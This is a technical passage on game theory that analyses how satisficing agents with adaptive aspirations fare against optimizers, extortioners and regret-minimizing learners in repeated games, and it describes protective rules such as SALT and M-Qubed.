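Two satisficers with aspirations near 3 rarely cooperate from the first round. If they choose at random when dissatisfied and settle the first time they both cooperate, they search for an average of 7 rounds and lose 8 points each. Each point lost adds half a round to the threshold, bringing it to 164. The search can take longer because a player that exploits its partner while searching may come to expect slightly more than 3.

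Assuming random choice also overstates the damage. In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, the size of the shortfall matters, so the satisficer would abandon cooperation more readily than defection. If the chance of switching is proportional to the shortfall, a satisficer with an aspiration of 3 cooperates in about 40 percent of rounds, and in fewer as the aspiration falls. Its total loss is about 55 points instead of 80. After the first few rounds the optimizer averages at most 2.6 points per round, less than the 3 that two cooperating satisficers each earn, so the threshold drops from 160 rounds to a handful.

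Simulations suggest that satisficers can quickly learn to defect against a constant defector and still cooperate with each other. Masuda and Nakamura (2010), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, used the standard payoffs and a rule under which players respond sharply to success and failure. With a persistence of 0.7, a satisficer playing 1,000 rounds against a constant defector rarely cooperated and earned about 1 per round, even though 2 percent of its actions were random mistakes. At that persistence, by the formula above, an aspiration of 3 would fall to 1 in four or five rounds. Yet two such players mostly cooperated with each other. After mutual defection, each is almost certain to switch, so both return to cooperation together before their aspirations have fallen far.

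An aspiration that cannot fall gives no such protection. If it stays fixed at 2, the satisficer keeps cooperating half the time and earns 0.5 per round. The optimizer averages 3, so it can invade however long partnerships last. Masuda and Nakamura point out that a sharply responding player with a fixed aspiration between 1 and 3 behaves like Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Constant defectors exploit Pavlov in the same way.

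The example also assumes that payoffs contain no noise. Suppose each payoff is randomly 0.5 higher or lower than its value in the table. A satisficer that has learned to defect now gets only 0.5 half the time, which is below its aspiration, so it tries cooperation again. Its aspiration settles at about 0.67, and it cooperates in a third of all rounds indefinitely. It averages about 0.67 and the optimizer about 2.33. With noise of this size, the satisficer is no longer secure, even against an opponent that never changes its action.

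### Aspirations that start too low

A satisficer whose aspiration starts at or below 0 is much more vulnerable. If it cooperates in the first round, it gets 0, which meets its aspiration, so it cooperates again. Without a tremble, its aspiration never rises above 0, so it keeps cooperating forever and the optimizer earns 5 every round. An upward tremble would end this, since even an aspiration of 0.1 makes a payoff of 0 unacceptable.

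A satisficer with an aspiration between 0 and 1 does well against a constant defector. It rejects cooperation and accepts defection from the start, so it loses about one point on average. But a satisficer with the high aspirations that help two satisficers cooperate loses 80 points against an optimizer.

Crandall and Goodrich prove a more general result about opponents that never change their action. Their lemma covers any game in which each player chooses from a finite set of actions, and it has two conditions:

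1. The opponents play fixed, unmixed actions.
2. The satisficer's initial aspiration is at least its maximin value.

If the satisficer settles on an action, that action has a positive probability of paying at least the maximin value, and high enough persistence brings this probability as close to 1 as desired. While its aspiration is above the maximin value, the satisficer can settle only on an action that pays more than that value. If the aspiration falls below that value, it first passes through a range in which the action that guarantees the maximin value satisfies the agent and worse actions do not. An agent with four actions has a 1 in 4 chance of picking that action in each round it spends in this range, and higher persistence keeps it there longer.

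With only two actions, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the satisficer can hardly miss. More actions make it possible to settle on something slightly worse than the best reply. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, analyse this in their contribution game, where each agent divides M units between itself and the group. Against agents that give nothing, the best reply is to give nothing too, which pays 0. If the satisficer's aspiration slips below 0 before it tries this, it may settle on giving one unit and go on giving it indefinitely. They prove that the probability of avoiding such an outcome is at least

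1 − (M/(M + 1))^T,

where T, the minimum number of rounds in which only giving nothing is good enough, is at least log((M − 1)/M)/log λ − 1.

With ten units and a persistence of 0.99, the formula guarantees a probability of only about 60 percent. At 0.999 it guarantees more than 99.99 percent, though learning is slower. A near miss reduces an agent's payoff only slightly. With two agents and k at 0.6, an agent that gives one unit too many earns 0.025 less per round, compared with the 1 that each agent earns under full cooperation.

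Stimpson and Goodrich infer that even a clever opponent would gain little from a satisficer, because the satisficer will soon respond to defection by defecting too. This holds if the opponent keeps defecting, but an opponent that pumps the satisficer's aspirations back up can repeat the exploitation.

### When the optimizer has a reason to coordinate

In a coordination game the optimizer's best action depends on what it expects the satisficer to do, so the lemma no longer applies. Roy (2000), in *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate*, modelled a satisficer and a myopic best responder that play such a game indefinitely. One interpretation is that two firms make investments that are worth more together. The managers of one firm keep to projects that meet a profit target, while those of the other pick whatever maximizes immediate profit. One of Roy's examples has these payoffs,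 with the satisficer's first:

| | Optimizer plays H | Optimizer plays L |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisficer plays H** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Satisficer plays L** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The optimizer knows the satisficer's rule and uses it to predict the satisficer's next action, but ignores how its choice will affect the satisficer's later aspirations. With these payoffs, the optimizer plays H if it thinks the satisficer will play H with probability greater than 1/2. The satisficer's aspiration stays between 0 and 4. The further its payoff falls below that aspiration, the more likely it is to switch actions.

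Without errors, play always settles into one of the two equilibria, with both players choosing H or both choosing L. Two satisficers could also get stuck choosing different actions, but an optimizer that foresees a mismatch changes its action. Once both play H, the satisficer gets 4, the most it can expect, and neither player has a reason to switch. Once both play L, a satisficer that expects 1 or less stays, and so does the optimizer. Even a satisficer that expects slightly more than 1 may keep playing L until its aspiration has fallen to 1. High initial aspirations make it more likely that both players end up choosing H.

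The two players earn the same in either equilibrium, so the optimizer does not profit at the satisficer's expense, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. But both may keep earning 1 when they could earn 4.

### Errors by the optimizer

Suppose the optimizer occasionally plays the wrong action. If it plays H by mistake in the poor equilibrium, the satisficer gets 3 from L, which raises its aspiration. The optimizer then returns to L, and the satisficer's payoff drops back to 1. If its aspiration rose enough, the satisficer is now so likely to switch that the optimizer plays H in anticipation. Either the satisficer switches and both play H, or it stays at L and gets another 3, which raises its aspiration again. This continues until both play H.

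Aspirations must adjust fast for this to work. Suppose a dissatisfied satisficer repeats its action with probability 1/(1 + shortfall). The optimizer then prefers H only if the shortfall exceeds 1, and one payoff of 3 raises the satisficer's aspiration enough only if the aspiration's persistence is below 0.5. In Roy's second example, mutual H yields 10 instead of 4. The optimizer will then try H at a 1 in 8 chance of success, so any persistence below about 0.93 is enough.

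According to Roy's theorem, under this condition the pair spends almost all its time in the good equilibrium when errors are very rare. The proof in the 2000 version supports a weaker claim. It shows that one error always leads from the poor equilibrium to the good one but does not always lead back. This guarantees that the pair spends more than half its time in the good equilibrium, but in the first example it may do no better than that. With a persistence of 0.2, an error at the good equilibrium gives the satisficer 0 and cuts its aspiration from 4 to 0.8. Four times out of five it switches to L. The optimizer expects this and plays L too, and the payoff of 1 now meets the satisficer's aspiration. The pair then spends about 56 percent of its time at H. In the second example, with a persistence of 0.9, the satisficer's aspiration is still 9 after such an error. It rejects the payoff of 1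 and the pair always returns to H, so the stronger claim holds in that example.

Karandikar and colleagues needed aspirations to adjust slowly for two satisficers to coordinate. Roy attributes the difference to how many players must find the poor equilibrium unacceptable. When two satisficers miscoordinate, one may get a high payoff and the other a low one. Both must still find the poor equilibrium unacceptable afterwards, so the aspiration of the player with the low payoff must not fall too fast. Against an optimizer, only the satisficer must find it unacceptable, and it will if its aspiration rises quickly after a single high payoff.

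Roy's condition depends on the satisficer getting 3 from a mismatch. In the coordination game described at the start, the satisficer gets 0 from a mismatch, and slow adjustment works better. If the optimizer errs in that game's poor equilibrium, the satisficer gets 0 when it expected 1. With the same switching probabilities as before, the satisficer then has an even chance of moving to H, which is enough for the optimizer to play H too. After an error in the good equilibrium, a slow satisficer still expects nearly 3, so it does not settle for 1.

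### Errors by the satisficer

If only the satisficer errs, by occasionally forming the wrong aspiration, the pair ends up in the good equilibrium almost all the time at any speed of adjustment. In the poor equilibrium, an upward error makes the payoff of 1 unacceptable, and with some probability the players then reach H. In the good equilibrium, an error can only lower the aspiration, because Roy caps it at the highest payoff. A satisficer that expects less than 4 is still satisfied with 4, so it keeps playing H, and so does the optimizer.

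This result depends on the upper limit on aspirations. A satisficer that could come to expect 5 would sometimes abandon H, and Roy conjectures that the speed of adjustment would then matter again. The speed of adjustment also matters when both players err, and the condition is the same as when only the optimizer errs.

### An optimizer that looks ahead

Roy notes that a patient optimizer can leave the poor equilibrium without waiting for an error. It can play H until the satisficer expects more than 1, return to L to disappoint it, and then join it in playing H. With the payoffs in the table, a persistence of 0.9 and the same switching probabilities, this takes seven rounds of H, and the optimizer loses one point in each. Each round in which both play H then earns the optimizer three points more than before, so it soon makes up the loss, and the satisficer also gains. In games where the players'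 interests conflict, an optimizer that plans ahead can use the same control over aspirations against the satisficer.

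## How an opponent that models the satisficer can exploit it

When the players' interests conflict, an optimizer that models the satisficer can influence its aspiration level to lure it away from a safe action. How much the satisficer loses depends on its persistence and on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the optimizer usually has little to gain from exploiting the satisficer.

### Pumping

Crandall and Goodrich call this method pumping and illustrate it with the game below. The table shows the satisficer's payoffs. The game is zero-sum, so the opponent loses whatever the satisficer gains.

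| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | −9 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

The satisficer can guarantee itself 2 by playing B. The opponent wants the satisficer to play A, so that it can answer with b and win 9. But a satisficer with an aspiration of 2 or less never switches away from B, because B always yields at least 2, so the opponent must first raise the satisficer's aspiration. In Crandall and Goodrich's example, the opponent can see both the aspiration and the satisficer's next action. With a starting aspiration of 2 and a persistence of 0.9, one cycle could go as follows.

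| Round | Satisficer | Opponent | Payoff | New aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | a | 3 | 2.10 |
| 2 | B | b | 2 | 2.09 |
| 3 | A | b | −9 | 0.98 |
| 4 | B | b | 2 | 1.08 |

In round 1 the opponent gives up one point to lift the aspiration above 2. In round 2 B yields its usual 2, which is now below the aspiration, so the satisficer starts choosing at random. In round 3 it happens to choose A and loses 9. By round 4 its aspiration is so low that B satisfies it again. The opponent now plays b for about 20 rounds, while the aspiration climbs back towards 2, and then starts again with another payoff of 3.

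An opponent that follows this routine holds the satisficer to an average of about 1.3 per round at a persistence of 0.9. The average rises to about 1.93 at 0.99 and about 1.99 at 0.999. Crandall and Goodrich's simulations show the same trend, with the average approaching 2 as persistence approaches 1.

The updating formula explains why. Each payoff moves the aspiration by a fixed fraction, 1 − λ, of the gap between the two. Over a long match the upward and downward moves must nearly cancel, so the average payoff must nearly equal the average aspiration. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, Masuda and Nakamura could not tell the two averages apart. To hold the satisficer's average payoff well below 2, the opponent would have to keep the satisficer's aspiration well below 2. Only a payoff of −9 can push the aspiration below 2, and each one lowers it by about 11 × (1 − λ), or 0.11 when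 the persistence λ is 0.99. These losses stop as soon as the satisficer happens to pick B.

### A trap that lasts

High persistence protects the satisficer less when it has a third action almost as good as its safe one. Crandall and Goodrich's second game is also zero-sum, and the table again shows the satisficer's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays a | Opponent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | −9 | 4 |
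| **B** | 3 | 2 |
| **C** | 1.8 | 1 |

B still guarantees 2. But if pumping drives the aspiration below 1.8 and the satisficer then tries C while the opponent plays a, the payoff of 1.8 satisfies it. The opponent can then stop pumping and play a forever, and the satisficer will keep earning 1.8. At a persistence of 0.99, two losses of 9 in a row lower an aspiration from just above 2 to below 1.8, and each attempt succeeds about one time in four. At 0.999, it takes about 18 such losses, and the chance per attempt is well below one in a thousand, though an opponent that keeps trying will still succeed eventually.

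Because an opponent with this much information is an extreme case, Crandall and Goodrich also tested WoLF-PHC, an ordinary learning algorithm that knows only its own actions and payoffs. It gradually shifts its action probabilities towards whichever action has earned the most, and shifts them faster when it is losing. It learned to exploit the satisficer in this game at a persistence of 0.99, but at 0.999 the satisficer earned more than 2 per round.

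WoLF-PHC learned to mix its two actions, which can have the same effect as deliberate pumping because B then yields sometimes 3 and sometimes 2. The payoffs of 3 lift the aspiration above 2, and the next payoff of 2 makes the satisficer look for another action. Crandall and Goodrich caution that WoLF-PHC, if it adjusted its own learning parameters, might also exploit the slower satisficer. High persistence therefore does not make the basic rule secure, though they designed a variant that blocks pumping.

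### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma allows a different kind of exploitation, which does not require the exploiter to watch the other player's aspiration. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix the ratio in which the two share the gains from cooperation. They measure each player's surplus, the amount by which its average payoff exceeds the 1 that mutual defection pays. An extortioner enforces

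own average − 1 = χ × (other's average − 1),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. The extortioner needs to remember only the last round. The table shows their example with a factor of 3.

| Last round (extortioner, other) | Payoffs | Own surplus − 3 × other's surplus | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −13 | 1/2 |
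| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that such a strategy works. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the extortioner's chance of cooperating drops from 1 to 11/13 after mutual cooperation, a change of −4/26. After it exploits the other player, the chance rises from 0 to 7/26. In every row, the change is 1/26 of the number in the third column. The chance of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling forever, so these changes average zero over a long match. The numbers in the third column must then average zero too, so the extortioner's surplus is three times the other player's.

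The proof holds whatever the other player does, and Press and Dyson show that the other player cannot avoid the result by changing strategy from round to round. They call this wider family zero-determinant strategies because their own proof makes the determinant of a matrix equal to zero. Some of these strategies fix the other player's average payoff at a chosen value between 1 and 3.

Against this extortioner, a player maximizes its own average payoff by always cooperating. It then earns 1.91 per round, while the extortioner earns 3.73. Press and Dyson simulated a player that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own payoff. In all of their many runs with an extortion factor of 5, the player ended up cooperating fully, earning 1.59 per round to the extortioner's 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens.

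Extortion can also emerge from training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that accounted for their opponents' learning developed strategies much like Press and Dyson's when trained against simple learners.

### What a satisficer does against an extortioner

The outcome against a satisficer depends on its aspiration level, because a satisficer does not look for its best reply. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2011) sorts players with fixed aspirations into five types by which payoffs satisfy them. The next table applies part of that scheme to the extortioner with a factor of 3, assuming that a dissatisfied satisficer always switches.

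| Fixed aspiration | Long-run behaviour | Satisficer | Extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0, cooperates first | Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Between 0 and 1 | Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 5 | Keeps switching | 1.45 | 2.36 |

The satisficer with the lowest aspiration earns the most against the extortioner. It accepts a payoff of 0, so it keeps cooperating however often the extortioner defects, which happens to be the best reply. The same satisficer would earn nothing against a constant defector.

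A satisficer with an aspiration between 1 and 3 does better if it chooses at random when dissatisfied, as in Crandall and Goodrich's version, than if it always switches. It then averages 1.58 and the extortioner 2.74. The two cooperate in more than a quarter of all rounds, whereas the always-switching satisficer never reaches mutual cooperation with the extortioner in the long run.

If the aspiration adapts slowly, it settles near the average payoff of 1.58, which is still between 1 and 3, so the satisficer's behaviour does not change and the extortion continues. With fast adjustment, a few bad rounds can push the aspiration below 1. Mutual defection is then good enough for the satisficer, and since this extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, both players earn 1 from then on, unless a tremble restarts the process. The switch to lasting mutual defection will probably happen within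 a few dozen rounds at a persistence of 0.9, but would usually take thousands at 0.99. Fast adjustment thus ends the extortion, but it lowers the satisficer's payoff by 0.58 per round and the extortioner's by 1.74.

### Fixed and adaptive aspirations

An opponent cannot raise a fixed aspiration, but it can exploit one that is set too high. In the first zero-sum game, a satisficer whose aspiration is fixed anywhere between −9 and 2 soon settles on B. If the aspiration is fixed at 2.5, the opponent only has to play b in every round. Neither action then satisfies the satisficer, so it chooses at random and averages −3.5 for the whole match. An adaptive satisficer that starts at 2.5 suffers the same losses at first, but they lower its aspiration until B satisfies it.

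A satisficer with a fixed aspiration is therefore safe from this exploitation only if someone has set the aspiration correctly, which may require knowing the payoff table. Likewise, in the prisoner's dilemma, a constant defector can indefinitely exploit a satisficer whose aspiration is fixed at 2, but not one whose aspiration adapts. Against the extortioner, both kinds of satisficer do equally well, as long as the adaptive aspiration stays above 1. Adaptive aspirations let an opponent exploit the satisficer repeatedly by pumping, but they also limit how much the opponent can take each time.

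### Players that refuse to yield

Press and Dyson noted that a player that recognizes extortion can resist by refusing to cooperate fully, which hurts both players, in the hope that the extortioner will lower its demand. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that people often do this. Refusing achieves nothing against an extortioner whose strategy is fixed.

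Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the situation by fixing the strategy of the player facing extortion and letting the extortioner choose its factor. They call a strategy unbending if the extortioner's own average falls as its factor rises. One example is a generous player whose average is always twice as far below 3 as its partner's. Against this player, an extortioner with a factor of 3 averages 2.2, and one with a factor of 1.5 averages 2.5. As the factor approaches 1, which means equal shares, the extortioner's average approaches 3. Its average falls at higher factors because the surplus shrinks faster than the extortioner's share of it grows.

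Chen and Fu also examine Pavlov, the always-switching satisficer with a fixed aspiration between 1 and 3. Pavlov is unbending only if the payoffs for defecting against a cooperator and for cooperating against a defector add up to less than two players earn together from mutual defection. The standard payoffs don't meet this condition, since 5 + 0 is more than 1 + 1, and the extortioner's average against Pavlov rises from 2 towards 2.67 as its factor grows. In a harsher game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, Pavlov does better than an extortioner with a factor of 2, averaging −0.23 against the extortioner's −0.45, though both would be better off defecting.

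The satisficer that chooses at random falls between these cases. An extortioner averages 3 against it when demanding an equal share, about 2.74 at extortion factors of 2 to 3, and up to 2.84 at very high factors. The satisficer is not strictly unbending, because the average rises again at high factors, but an extortioner still earns the most by demanding an equal share. This is also true when the aspiration adapts. A very greedy extortioner leaves the satisficer with an average only just above 1, so the satisficer's aspiration can easily fall below 1, which ends all cooperation.

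### Whether extortion lasts in a population

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each demands a larger surplus than the other, and both demands can be met only if there is no surplus, so both earn 1. The invasion condition can be checked for extortioners with a factor of 3 and satisficers that choose at random. Against a satisficer, another satisficer earns 3 and an extortioner earns 2.74. Against an extortioner, a satisficer earns 1.58 and another extortioner earns 1. In a large population with long partnerships, satisficers therefore do better at every mix and drive the extortioners out, even though an extortioner outscores a satisficer whenever the two play each other.

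Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund reached a similar result by simulating the evolution of strategies that remember one round. Except in very small populations, evolution did not favour extortioners, but they helped cooperation spread. An extortioner does as well as a constant defector in a population of defectors, so extortioners can become common through drift, and Pavlov can then replace them. Adami and Hintze (2012) likewise found, in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, that such strategies are not evolutionarily stable unless their users can recognize each other and extort only outsiders. In Chen and Fu's simulations of 100 players using several strategies, extortion almost vanished when selection was strong.

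Small populations are different because a player's rivals are also its partners. With only two players, the winner's strategy spreads. Chen and Fu use a formula for which of two strategies evolution favours in a population of a given size. With the payoffs above, evolution favours the satisficer over the extortioner in populations of five or more.

Extortion can also last when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. When the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating, and the hosts evolved to extort them. In one case the hosts ended up with more than 90 percent of the surplus. The same might happen between a firm that rarely changes its policy and customers who adjust quickly.

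### Steering players that minimize regret

An opponent can also manipulate optimizers that learn. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked what a planner can earn against a regret minimizer. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the planner could earn by announcing a strategy, possibly randomized, and letting the other player choose its best reply.

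They proved that the planner can get as close to this value per round as it likes, whatever regret-minimizing method the learner uses, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. In every round, the planner plays the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best reply. Any other action then gives the learner a lower payoff, so the share of rounds in which it can use other actions shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. The Stackelberg value is never below what the planner would earn in a Nash equilibrium, and is often above it.

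The planner cannot do better than this in three cases:

- The game is zero-sum, or the payoffs always add up to the same constant.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has no "swap regret", meaning that it could not have gained by replacing one of its actions with another in all the rounds where it used the first.

Outside these cases, the planner can sometimes earn much more. Many common methods, including the multiplicative weights algorithm, mostly play whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. The game below is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the planner's payoff listed first.

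| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner plays Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Planner plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value here is 0. Suppose the planner plays Top for the first 500 rounds of a 1,000-round match and Bottom for the last 500. During the first half the learner plays Left, whose total rises to 50, while Mid's total falls to −500. After the planner switches to Bottom, Left's total falls to 0 within 50 rounds. Mid would now be the learner's best reply, but its total stays below Right's total of 0 until the match ends, so the learner plays Right. The planner earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole match. The learner earns a total of 0, and it has no regret because no single action would have earned it more.

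As in pumping, the planner first gives the learner misleading experience and then profits while the learner still relies on it. A satisficer stores its experience in one number and a regret minimizer in one number per action, and an opponent can manipulate either.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) extends the planner's guarantee of the Stackelberg value to games in which the learner has private information, again under mild conditions. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) shows that this guarantee can fail with two or more learners. The planner can be sure only of a weaker benchmark, which allows the learners to coordinate their replies. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) measures a planner by its "Stackelberg regret", which is how far its payoff falls short of the Stackelberg value.

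Regret minimizers are nevertheless safer than satisficers in zero-sum games. In the first pumping game, a regret minimizer would average at least 2 in the long run against any opponent, which the basic satisficing rule cannot guarantee at any fixed persistence.

### When the planner does better by cooperating

In a zero-sum game the planner can gain only what the satisficer loses, but in the prisoner's dilemma it can instead earn 3 points per round through mutual cooperation. Suppose again that a dissatisfied satisficer chooses at random. Defecting against it then also averages 3 points per round. Defecting against a satisfied partner gives the planner 5 points instead of 3, but only once. To restore cooperation later, the planner must cooperate in a round when it could have defected against a cooperator, which gives up at least the 2 points it gained. With the standard payoffs, therefore,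 no plan can average more than 3 points per round in the long run, even if the planner can see the satisficer's next move.

A planner that knows when the match will end can still gain a little by cooperating until about 160 rounds before the end and then defecting. It switches at that point because a satisficer with a persistence of 0.99 takes about that long to settle on defection. The planner scores about 2 points more than it would by cooperating throughout, and the satisficer scores about 400 fewer. If the satisficer switches more readily after larger shortfalls, it cooperates less with a defector, and the planner loses by defecting early.

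A larger payoff for defecting against a cooperator can make it better for the planner to defect against a dissatisfied satisficer than to cooperate. This happens when that payoff plus the payoff for mutual defection exceeds twice the payoff for mutual cooperation. If defecting against a cooperator yielded 5.5, for example, the planner would average 3.25 while the satisficer was still searching. The planner could then gain by repeatedly cooperating until the satisficer's aspiration is high and then defecting until that aspiration has nearly fallen to 1.

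The next table compares what a planner can earn per round against different opponents in a long match of the standard prisoner's dilemma, with an extortion factor of 3.

| Opponent | Planner's approach | Planner | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret minimizer | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Learner that improves its whole strategy | Extort | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Satisficer that chooses at random | Extort | 2.74 | 1.58 |
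| Satisficer that chooses at random | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |

The regret minimizer is impossible to exploit here, but it is a poor partner. Cooperating always earns it at least one point less than defecting against the same move, so it ends up defecting almost all the time. The learner that improves its whole strategy, by contrast, learns that cooperation brings a better response, which makes it the most profitable opponent to extort. A purely selfish planner has reason to cooperate with the satisficer, because it earns more that way than by extorting it.

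## Making a satisficer hard to exploit, and how it fares in tournaments

Pumping works because the satisficer's aspiration rises again after each cycle, and the basic satisficing rule keeps no record of the payoff the agent lost by aspiring high last time. Crandall and Goodrich's SALT rule keeps such a record. SALT is secure, and it took over the population in a tournament against learning optimizers. In later tournaments with stronger optimizers, satisficers won some games and disappeared in others.

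### SALT step by step

SALT is short for "S-algorithm with learned trembles". In the model of Karandikar and colleagues, trembles change the aspiration at random. SALT records its payoffs after each tremble and directs later trembles towards aspirations that were followed by high payoffs. Like the basic rule, it needs only its own payoffs as input.

1. Play at random for a while, which with two actions means 4 to 80 rounds. Note the highest payoff so far and the lowest payoff of each action. The action whose lowest payoff is highest counts as the maximin action.
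2. Set the aspiration slightly above the highest payoff seen, and follow the basic satisficing rule.
3. In each round, end the current stretch of play with a small probability. Record the average payoff during the stretch next to the aspiration that began it.
4. Choose a new aspiration, favouring those with the best record.
5. If the new aspiration is no higher than the maximin value, play the maximin action for the whole stretch. Otherwise go back to the basic rule.

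In step 4, SALT considers two ranges of aspirations. One runs from just below the maximin value up to that value. The other runs from about the current aspiration to slightly above the highest payoff seen. For an aspiration it has never tried, SALT uses the results of nearby ones.

The choice is almost random at first, but favors higher-earning aspirations more with each tremble. With a typical setting from Crandall and Goodrich's experiments, an aspiration that has earned 0.7 more per round than another is 1.4 times as likely to be chosen after 10 trembles, and 33 times as likely after 100. SALT also trembles less often as it gains experience, especially when it is already doing about as well as it ever has. After 100 trembles, a typical agent trembles about once in 120 rounds if its aspiration is far below the best average on record, and about once in 1,000 rounds if the two are equal.

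In the first pumping game, playing B guarantees the satisficer 2 per round, while playing A can lose it 9. If SALT starts a stretch with an aspiration of 4, the opponent has a chance to pump it, and SALT might average 1.3. If it starts with an aspiration of 2, it plays B throughout and earns at least 2 per round. Once SALT has recorded both results, it chooses an aspiration of 2 more and more often. In the second pumping game, the satisficer could get trapped settling for 1.8 forever. SALT can fall into the same trap, but 1.8 is below the 2 it has recorded for B, so a tremble soon gets it out.

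### The security theorem

Crandall and Goodrich prove that SALT is secure in every repeated game with a finite set of actions, whatever the other players do. They make three assumptions:

1. If SALT averages less than its maximin value after trembling to some aspiration, its estimate for that aspiration is also below the maximin value.
2. SALT trembles to its maximin value or lower at least once.
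3. The probability that SALT chooses an aspiration without a top estimate shrinks to zero over time.

The first assumption holds if estimates depend little on distant aspirations. The second is very likely to hold because SALT never fully stops trembling and the maximin value is always among its options. The third holds because the choice keeps getting sharper.

In the proof, whenever SALT trembles to its maximin value or lower, it plays its maximin action for the whole stretch and earns at least the maximin value. Its estimate for that aspiration is therefore at least that high. If an opponent exploits SALT at all higher aspirations, its estimates for those aspirations are lower. SALT eventually chooses the maximin value as its aspiration nearly every time, and from then on it plays the maximin action.

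An opponent might try to get around this by giving SALT good payoffs for a long time while its aspiration is high, then exploiting it. The early payoffs would keep the estimate up for a while. But SALT has already earned those payoffs, and it leaves once the average falls below the maximin value, so the opponent can take back little more than it gave. An opponent could also hide its worst reply during the opening phase, so that A looks safe. SALT keeps updating its model of the game, and the first payoff of −9 would correct the mistake.

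The guarantee is modest because it refers to the maximin value without randomization. Crandall and Goodrich tested SALT in 50 random zero-sum games with five actions per player and payoffs between −8 and 8. SALT lost slightly to WoLF-PHC and to Exp3, a regret minimizer that needs only its own payoffs, but it beat Q-learning. Against all three, SALT did a little better than the basic rule. Crandall and Goodrich conclude that other algorithms are preferable when a designer knows the game is purely competitive, and they suggest that SALT could switch to Exp3 instead of the maximin action when it needs protection.

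Learned trembles also help two satisficers cooperate when high starting aspirations are not enough. In one test game, the row player has a safe action worth 88, and the best outcome for both pays 100 to the row player and 75 to the column player. If both start with an aspiration of 100, the row player's falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. The row player then settles for the safe action, which leaves the column player with 50 at most. Two SALT agents avoid this because the column player learns to reset its aspiration to about 75, while the row player resets its aspiration to 100.

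SALT takes longer to learn, however. In random games with five actions, pairs using the basic rule settled within about 100 rounds when they started from their highest possible payoff, while SALT needed many more. SALT's payoff also dropped sharply in Stimpson and Goodrich's contribution game as the number of players grew, unless Crandall and Goodrich made it explore aspirations for much longer.

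### Rules that remember more

SALT uses only its own payoffs. An agent with more information can detect how its partner responds to its actions. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) describes such a rule, M-Qubed, which uses its own payoff table and the other player's actions.

M-Qubed estimates the total future payoff of each action it could take next, given the actions both players took in the last round. It counts each further round 5 percent less than the one before. All estimates start at the highest possible value, 20 if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and M-Qubed usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Experience lowers the estimates until some pattern of play yields the estimated payoff, much as a satisficer's aspiration falls until an outcome meets it.

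M-Qubed protects itself by keeping a tally of how far its total payoff has fallen behind its maximin value. The designer sets a limit on this loss. The probability that M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy is

(loss so far / limit)^10,

which is 0.1 percent at half the limit and 35 percent at nine tenths. Once the loss reaches the limit, M-Qubed plays the maximin strategy for the rest of the match. Its total expected loss is therefore bounded, and the average loss per round shrinks to zero. This guarantee is stronger than SALT's because the maximin strategy may involve randomizing. In rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that knew its strategy in every round, M-Qubed lost nearly every round at first but was playing its maximin strategy after about 3,500 rounds. The drawback is that it never gives a reformed opponent a second chance.

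In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) let the satisficer choose among whole strategies instead of single actions. The agent follows one strategy for a few rounds, until a pair of actions recurs, then compares its average payoff over those rounds with its aspiration. If the average meets its aspiration, the agent keeps the strategy. If the average falls short, the agent either keeps the strategy, with a probability that falls as the shortfall grows, or picks another at random.

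Crandall's method generates twelve strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. One of them cooperates until the partner gains by defecting, then defects until the partner has lost that gain and slightly more. With the standard payoffs, a partner that defects once gains 2 points, then loses 4 by earning 1 instead of 3 in each of two rounds of punishment. If a satisficer settles on this strategy, cooperation becomes the better choice for an optimizer that can learn from such reactions. The basic satisficing rule cannot deliberately punish defection because it keeps no record of what its partner did.

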